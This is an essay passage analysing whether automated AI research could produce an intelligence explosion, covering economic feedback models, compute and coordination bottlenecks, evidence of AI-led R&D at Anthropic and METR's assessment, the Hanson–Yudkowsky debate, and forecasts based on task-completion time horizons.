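Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to work out how fast progress could become after full automation. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. The calculation assumes that r stays constant while efficiency grows more than 300-fold, and that nothing else becomes a bottleneck. But it starts from the present pace, so it leaves out the jump that automation itself would bring.

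The estimate of 1.40 for λ is odd. Duplicated work should keep λ at 1 or below, because a value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Researchers may help each other that much, but it is more likely that the data are poor at separating λ from β. If the ratio between them is right and λ is really 1, then β is 0.72 and the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months instead of 17. But if β is right and only λ is too high, the two almost cancel and progress doesn't accelerate.

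A more serious problem is that the AI industry's compute grew enormously during the years the data cover. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), give large gains only when developers use a lot of compute. Part of the measured software progress may therefore come from growing compute, and that part would not continue if the number of chips stopped growing. Since r is proportional to the measured growth in efficiency, the average r falls below 1 if growing compute was behind more than about 28% of that growth.

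Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most estimates count only improvements in the main stage of training and ignore what developers do to a model afterwards, such as teaching it to use tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual improvements of this kind often helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute, at least in particular domains. Measuring research effort by counting authors could bias the result in either direction. For example, computer vision researchers borrow ideas from people who never publish on vision. If that outside group grew faster than the field did, research effort grew faster than the author count, and r is lower than estimated.

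The estimates also measure how much compute it takes to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how much it takes to run one. Nobody knows how similar r is for training and running. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve the data. I think the estimates make an accelerating loop plausible, but they are nowhere near good enough to tell r = 1.3 from r = 0.8.

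### Can more thinking make up for too few experiments?

The model so far treats thinking as the only input to research. AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers may just wait to run experiments on the same chips. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A larger team might choose its experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones, or it might find that it can't know what works without trying it.

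Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, which economists apply to any two inputs. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to do the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more compute per researcher. It is Jones's bottleneck parameter in another form, since θ = 1 − 1/σ, and his main setting of −1 corresponds to a σ of one half. The condition for software progress to keep accelerating changes with σ:

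| How well researchers can replace compute | σ | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Above 1 | λ greater than β |
| Moderately | Exactly 1 | λ times labour's weight in research greater than β |
| Poorly | Below 1 | β below zero |

The last condition means that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

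To estimate σ, they used 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. In their first version of the test, they compared this price change with the change in compute per employee and found a σ of 2.58, which puts AI research in the top row of the table.

Their second version accounts for the growth of the AI models themselves. Experiments on the largest models of 2016 may teach researchers little about those of 2024, so this version measures compute by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the newest models. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra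 experiments.

The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a full-sized experiment. A unit of compute became cheaper, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as people do when they switch to a cheaper substitute. But models grew so fast that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and the companies still spent a growing share on experiments. This suggests that they had no good substitute for experiments, just as a household that spends a growing share of its income on heating as fuel prices rise probably has no good substitute for fuel.

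Neither result deserves much confidence. The economists had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second version, because it fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which could produce a σ near zero even if researchers were good at replacing experiments. The first version has better data but ignores the size of the models. Adding model size changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if the first version were right.

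AI companies might also get around the shortage. If researchers could use a model a thousandth of the usual size to predict how a full-sized one would behave, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Such predictions already work for some questions, and AI researchers might get better at making them. Forethought adds that algorithmic progress has reduced the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu essentially reply that this progress also increases the effective size of the newest models, so the number of full-sized experiments stays the same.

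Even a bottleneck that stops the loop might leave room for a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates what would happen if someone added unlimited superintelligent labour to AI R&D today. With θ at −0.2, software progress would become about 30 times as fast and then accelerate no further. With θ at −1, and compute and labour equally important, it would become at most twice as fast. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on θ, which, like the key number in Jones's model of science, nobody has measured well.

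### The work that people still do

All these calculations assume that AI can do every part of AI R&D. If people still have to do some of it, their part also limits the speed-up. By Amdahl's law, the largest possible speed-up is tenfold if people keep 10% of the work and a hundredfold if they keep 1%. Progress would therefore stop accelerating unless people's share kept shrinking, which would keep raising the limit.

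Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek examine this case in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that explosive growth is possible in principle even if some tasks resist automation, provided that AI takes over R&D fast enough in both software and hardware. Automating hardware R&D lets compute grow as well, which relieves the other bottleneck. The paper does not forecast whether AI will meet this condition. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold up the rest.

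Data and time could also slow the loop. The supply of text on the internet will probably grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models practise on problems with answers that a computer can check. AI R&D is partly like this, since an AI researcher can change a training method and see whether the result improves. But the largest training runs take three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten them. The time that one full round of improvement takes, called the generation time, limits how fast the loop can run.

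### Has the loop begun?

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March and under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise.

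ITHome's *Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaborative or higher, and none was rated as fully autonomous.

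A model may overrate its own contribution, and the share of tasks it does doesn't measure its share of progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from work that people and AI do together. But if the method stayed the same, the rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is hard to explain by overrating alone.

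According to a September report that Patel describes, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 at the end of August. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth a lot of compute, but these spending figures don't measure how much the research produced.

Output is harder to measure. Anthropic says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues in a July note (Kwa, 2026) that every standard economic model implies coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher can get done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption, since AI systems can easily write more code than a task needs, and some of Kwa's colleagues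 disagree with his argument. Even if researchers are more productive, progress does not speed up in proportion if they have to share the same chips.

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, without payment. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

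METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

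METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role. Anthropic's employees disagreed with each other, and in informal polls some put the speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR gave those estimates little weight because people had answered without much thought. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

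Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and information about bottlenecks, which are close to what someone would need to estimate r and σ properly.

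We have some reason to trust METR's judgement over Anthropic's public account. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. A confidential version was less certain, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

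### One speed-up or a continuing acceleration?

A company can double its pace of research without entering a loop that feeds on itself. In the standard model, a single improvement in tools raises the pace once, and the depletion effect then gradually reverses the gain. Suppose AI assistance doubles the pace, from one efficiency doubling every six months to one every three, and after that neither the tools nor the workforce improves. With β = 0.4, the pace returns to its original level after about nine months. To sustain the faster pace, the company needs more staff, more compute or better AI, and only better AI comes from the loop.

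METR's figure compares the average pace in two periods, so it cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the second. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't involve a feedback loop. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason through problems step by step. Coding agents were not good enough at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled and then stayed about constant. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from this kind of training a year later. The newest models are not improving at about four times the original rate, as they should be if AI assistance had sped up the whole field again.

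METR partly agrees, since it thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's answer depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another commenter (dprkay, 2026) replotted the scores that METR could publish. The scores are consistent with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A new family of models would explain only the one-time jump, while the faster progress afterward would be expected if AI were assisting research. However, the chart includes so few models that other explanations also fit.

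Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They call acceleration self-sustaining when AI alone can keep speeding up AI progress, without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires at least this. Going twice as fast is not enough for Anthropic to meet the test, because people still supervise or take part in nearly all of its research. Drawing on the same work, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

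## How fast could AI self-improvement run?

If newer AI systems cross that threshold and progress starts to speed itself up, the standard model puts no limit on the pace. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers always makes progress 52% faster, whether the number rises from ten to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion. The model therefore implies that a company with enough researchers could get a century of AI progress in an afternoon. In the summer of 2026, Trammell and Ord gave different reasons why this cannot be right. Trammell's reason is about how many researchers can usefully work at once, and Ord's is about how long each round of improvement takes.

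### How many researchers can work at once?

Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply. The factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. Someone has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, and the factory will probably need several rounds of this. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting the engineers test many changes at once. Better robots might also let them rebuild the line much faster. But at any given moment, their tools limit how much research effort they can use.

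Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology", and adds it to the standard model as a ceiling:

*useful research = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that current technology can use at once)*

In AI research, part of this ceiling comes from steps that have to happen in order. A training run is a long series of calculations, many of which depend on earlier results. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems are serial by nature. One example is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change repeatedly based on the state of their neighbours. For some of these grids, the only known way to find the thousandth state is to work through nearly all the earlier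 ones.

A company can't get around this by trying every possible model at once, either. Suppose a model has ten trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each can take only two values. There are then 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that a device storing them all, built with today's technology, would be so wide that light could not cross it even in many times the age of the universe.

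The other part of the ceiling comes from coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid overlapping plans, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among the promising ideas. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, to teams of people and AI. The rule is that the communication burden grows with the square of the team's size, because every pair of members may need to talk. Ten people make 45 pairs, and a million AI researchers make about 500 billion. Managers and shared records make most of those conversations unnecessary, and copies of an AI system can share records very easily. Trammell therefore thinks switching from human to machine researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

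After that, the loop depends on how quickly the ceiling keeps rising. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which the table illustrates with numbers from the standard model. It uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, starts with efficiency doubling every six months, and assumes that research effort has already reached the ceiling.

| How fast the ceiling rises | Rise each time efficiency doubles | What happens to progress | Time for ten doublings |
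|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as research effort | 100% | Accelerates as in the standard model | 2.9 years |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than research gets harder | 74% | Accelerates more gently | 3.9 years |
| Just fast enough for steady growth | 59% | Stays at the same rate | 5 years |

If the ceiling rose by less than 59% with each doubling, progress would slow down. So a fairly small difference in how quickly AI companies learn to organise their agents could decide whether AI progress accelerates. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been a tighter limit than the difficulty of using them together, so history doesn't help much here. In this model, a value of *r* above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, but estimates of *r* from past data remain useful because a value below 1 would still rule one out.

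Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or take more work to coordinate than they contributed. Researchers could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and see whether larger groups become worthwhile. The experiment would have to show whether a group slowed down because it was too large or because it had used up the easy ideas.

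The results would probably show more about coordination than about waiting, because a small model trains quickly. They would still improve on what is known now. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from about 10,000 agents, and that single run can't show whether 1,000 would have found it almost as soon.

### Why the length of each round matters

Even perfectly coordinated researchers can't benefit from the next AI system until it is ready. AI improves in rounds. A company uses its current system to design a better one, trains it, and then uses it to design the next. The standard model treats this growth as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately helped with the next.

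Ord compares AI self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own sound from a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. People can hardly hear steps that short, so a continuous model works well enough. But a round of AI improvement may take months or years, and Ord finds that this changes what kinds of growth are possible.

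Each round can add only a finite amount, so AI could reach a singularity in the mathematical sense only by completing infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The length of each round would have to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit, even though those rounds also shrink towards zero.

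Whether self-improvement produces a mathematical singularity, meaning infinite growth in a finite time, depends much more on how quickly the rounds get shorter than on how much each one adds. If they shorten quickly enough, adding the same small amount every round is enough, but without that, no finite improvement per round can produce a singularity, however large.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who wrote about it in 1985. Suppose AI researchers are trying to double the speed of the computers they run on, and their first success takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The total is

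*2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years*

After four years, the computers would be infinitely fast.

Now suppose no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds are unaffected and end after 3.75 years, but every later round takes three months. The table shows the results if each later round doubles the speed, and if the gains grow instead, with the fifth round tripling the speed, the sixth quadrupling it, and so on.

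| Years since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum, every round doubles speed | Three-month minimum, gains keep growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 times | 48 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times | 40,320 times |
| 6 | – | 8,192 times | About 319 million times |

If every round doubles the speed, growth settles into an exponential rate of 16-fold a year. If the gains keep growing, growth stays faster than exponential, with speed rising 840-fold in the fifth year and 7,920-fold in the sixth. Speed never becomes infinite, because only four rounds fit into a year. Physical limits would stop real computers long before they reached the last number in the table, but the example shows that growth can be extremely fast without a mathematical singularity.

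The largest training runs take about three months, sometimes longer. If AI progress became ten times as fast, training efficiency would double about every two weeks. It would double six or seven times during a three-month run, so by the end, the best available methods would be about a hundred times as efficient as the ones the run started with. A company would then do better to train for a shorter time and start again sooner.

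The three months are therefore partly a choice that suits today's pace. Chan and colleagues mention two other ways to shorten the wait. A company can keep improving the same model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. They say it is unclear how much either can help.

Ord expects there to be some minimum time that each round of improvement takes. Developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades and improving the main stage of training takes months, while an agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But an agent that only rewrites its own tools will probably run out of useful changes soon, because the model using them stays the same. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would accelerate while machines took over the work and the rounds got shorter. Progress would then continue at a fast but steady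 exponential rate until it approached some limit. He warns that even a steady rate could be dangerous, because if AI research went ten times as fast as it would with people alone, the world would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Could one project leave everyone else behind?

Early discussions of AI self-improvement asked whether it could happen literally overnight. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that few people still think it could, because experiments and training runs take time. The guide says it could happen over months. Where the acceleration would happen is still disputed.

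The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how fast AI could improve itself on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a guide to the exchange, they debated it again in person in 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014. ("Foom" means a sudden burst of self-improvement.) *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people would improve many technologies over decades, each building on the others' work, and nobody could point to the moment when everything changed. Yudkowsky expected extremely fast change once researchers started building human-like AI.

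Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could improve itself without much help from the rest of the world. Hanson asked how a small project could innovate faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else was already trying to innovate as fast as they could. He argued that powerful technologies rarely stay secret inside one project for long, and that most advances are small. Yudkowsky thought that although knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the leading country hasn't pulled far ahead of the next one because discoveries soon cross borders, so he argued that a project that kept its discoveries to itself could pull ahead.

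Hanson also relied on economic history, in which growth has sped up several times and each speedup eventually spread to the whole economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions why that trend should continue. For example, to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would wipe out humanity, the author would reason from what such a bomb does. This is a fair objection to relying on the trend alone, but economists and AI researchers disagree so much about how AI self-improvement would work that history still deserves some weight.

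If Hanson is right, rivals should catch up with the leading AI company quickly. Epoch AI has measured how long models stay in first place on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model had led for much more than three months by July 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the same data, first place has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models. A company can overtake its own model, so its lead may last longer than seven weeks.

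Slower developers aren't far behind the leaders. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was about three months in October 2025. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

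These short gaps support Hanson's view of how AI has developed so far. But *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) points out that the gaps probably understate the real leads, because companies don't always release their best models. OpenAI, for example, used an internal model for its Navier–Stokes proof.

Short gaps are also weaker evidence about a future in which progress is much faster. Today, a seven-week lead amounts to seven weeks of ordinary progress. If the leading company's AI systems made its research ten times as fast, it would gain about sixteen months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival achieved the same speedup. Even if the rival then stayed exactly seven weeks behind, its systems would be much less capable than the leader's. Ord mentions this widening gap as a danger of recursive self-improvement because it makes one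 company or country more likely to win outright.

METR's data may show an early sign of such a gap, because Anthropic's progress has sped up more than the whole field's since October 2025. But Anthropic may just be benefiting late from the training methods that sped up OpenAI's progress in 2024.

AI companies all depend on other firms for chips and electricity, however, and on customers to fund their research. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, better technology raises output across the economy, and the extra output funds more research. With software research fully automated and only 5% of the work automated in other sectors, the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. Ord's argument is a good reason to dismiss the infinite endpoint, but not the years of acceleration before it. On this account, Hanson and Yudkowsky could each be partly right, because rapid progress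 could begin in one company's software but need the rest of the economy to continue.

### From parity to a tenfold lead

Suppose AI reaches parity when it contributes as much useful research as all human researchers together, and a clear lead when it contributes ten times as much. How long it would take to go from parity to a clear lead depends mostly on which limit holds AI back. The table gives one illustration of each limit.

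| What limits AI research | Illustration | Time from parity to a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to coordinate more researchers | The ceiling rises 7% a year, as fast as the number of US researchers has grown | 34 years |
| Waiting for new chips | Each round takes two years and doubles useful research | 8 years |
| A ceiling that rises just fast enough for steady growth | Efficiency doubles every six months, and the ceiling rises 59% each time | 2.5 years |
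| Waiting for training runs | Each round takes three months and doubles useful research | 1 year |
| Only the difficulty of finding new ideas | The average estimates that Chan and colleagues use, starting from today's pace | 11 months |

The last two rows are almost equal, so a three-month minimum would hardly delay a tenfold lead. It would matter more afterwards, when progress without a minimum would keep speeding up. The 34 years in the first row is probably too long for AI research. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, the ability to coordinate researchers has probably grown at least as fast as their number, and AI agents should be easier to coordinate than people.

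All five rows measure useful research, not confirmed discoveries, which could take years longer in fields such as medicine.

Several limits can also apply at once, and the tightest one determines how fast progress can go. AI companies would have to overcome all of them for progress to take only months, and any one of them could stretch the time to years, so a gap of several years is somewhat more likely than one of several months. But the case for any particular limit is not strong. In a July note, METR lists several things that could make an acceleration stall, including shortages of data, compute or experiments. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

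## How soon could AI surpass human research, and how good are the forecasts?

To use an estimate of how long AI would take to go from parity with human research to a clear lead, planners also need a forecast of when parity will come, and hardly anyone makes one. Most forecasters predict either when AI will take over research inside AI companies or when it will outperform individual experts.

### What the current forecasts are about

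Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI R&D during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, with individual median forecasts between May and November. They mean an AI that a company would rather use on its own than have a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

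Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also expects fast progress, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

Ord is more cautious. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he calls an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely, and thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, could easily be more than a decade away. His 80% interval for AGI's arrival runs from about three years to more than a hundred. Ord recorded the interview on 2 July, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so his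 estimates may have changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, economists and other specialists. In the first results, from November 2025, the experts gave a "rapid" scenario for 2030 an average probability of 23%. They answered before most of the evidence from 2026 was available.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI over the best human team for AI R&D | Medians from May to November 2027 |
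| Mowshowitz | The same event | Under 50% in 2027; its absence by the end of 2028 would be surprising |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, among other feats | 23% by 2030 |
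| Ord, speaking to Wiblin | AI could take over the world and at least double scientific progress | Median of 2038 |

The first two rows cover only AI R&D, and the others cover many or all fields. None of the forecasters explicitly compares AI with humanity as a whole. Ord's event comes close, because if AI at least doubled the pace of science, it would contribute at least as much as people would have discovered without it.

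An early date for one of these events doesn't imply an early date for the rest. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI R&D much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. AI has already sped up research without running into a shortage of computing power. This is evidence against the strongest bottleneck theories, but Davidson thinks a shortage could still appear later.

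Ord adds that even a superintelligence might start out like an exceptionally bright graduate, with more raw ability than anyone but little practical experience. Running more copies wouldn't let it experience events that haven't happened yet. He thinks it could take six months to 20 years to become as competent as senior people, depending on the job.

### Extrapolating from longer and longer tasks

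Many of the forecasts of short timelines draw on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first estimates how long human experts need for each task in a large collection, mostly of software work. It then tests an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. An agent with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes an expert an hour, and it may still fail at many things a person can do in an hour.

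The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which means a tenfold increase every year. Extending the trend to a longer task takes one line of arithmetic:

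*months needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current horizon)*

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long as 27 hours. That is 6.2 doublings, which would take about 22 months, so AI would reach a time horizon of one working year around October 2028.

This date depends on the pace continuing. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 135 days in 2025. The date also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. METR's original study found that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, so requiring 80% reliability adds another 2.3 doublings.

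| Pace of doubling | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3.6 months, as in late 2026 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| Every 135 days, as in 2025 | March 2029 | January 2030 |
| Every 210 days, the older trend | June 2030 | October 2031 |

Errors in the current horizon have only a small effect on the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human completion times as exact. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the present pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and moves the date by about five weeks.

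The trend could also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach the working-year horizon in April 2028 and an infinite horizon in November 2029. An infinite horizon would mean that an agent could notice and repair its own mistakes well enough that longer tasks were no more likely to make it fail. The AI Futures Project's forecasters report that people disagree strongly about whether to expect this kind of acceleration, and that the assumption made about it can change the forecast enormously.

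A straight line on METR's chart also assumes that each tenfold increase in task length is an equally large step for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond half an hour the difficulty rose fairly steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models made the easier step mostly in 2023 and 2024, so measuring progress by task length may have exaggerated its speed in those years. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the longest horizon was already past 30 minutes by then.

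### Would a one-year horizon be enough?

Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to take over research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had assumed that this required a three-year horizon at 80% reliability, but he cut the requirement to one year after a new Claude model impressed him. At the present pace, that change alone brings the date forward by almost six months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

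Part of the difficulty is that METR needs tasks it can score. A researcher also decides which question deserves a year's work, and may not find out for several years whether the choice was good. METR has started to test this kind of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR does find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but it has no doubling time for them that forecasters could use to project a date.

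Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated on three measures of AI ability, mainly in programming and mathematics, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. Ord gives the example of an AI learning to run a profitable café. If it learned by trial and error, as models learn programming, it would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

AI looks much less capable in records of ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' use of AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests that the best models of September 2026 should complete 80% of tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts those estimates at about 12 and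 9 minutes.

The extrapolation exaggerates the gap somewhat. METR's 27 hours is for 50% success. At 80%, the figure would be closer to five hours, which is still more than 25 times OpenAI's. Naam discusses two other objections, that some tasks in the companies' data may be impossible for anyone and that Anthropic's models may be ahead of the others. But even after generous corrections, real work seems considerably harder for AI than METR's tasks.

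A 12-minute horizon would have to double 13.3 times to reach a working year. At METR's pace that would take four years, until the autumn of 2030, over a year later than METR's own figures imply for the same reliability. Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October is a stronger reason to doubt the short forecasts. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-run pace, but if the slower growth continues, METR's trend is a poor guide to when AI can do a researcher's job.

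### How past forecasts turned out

Early predictions were much too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year, I. J. Good wrote that people would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

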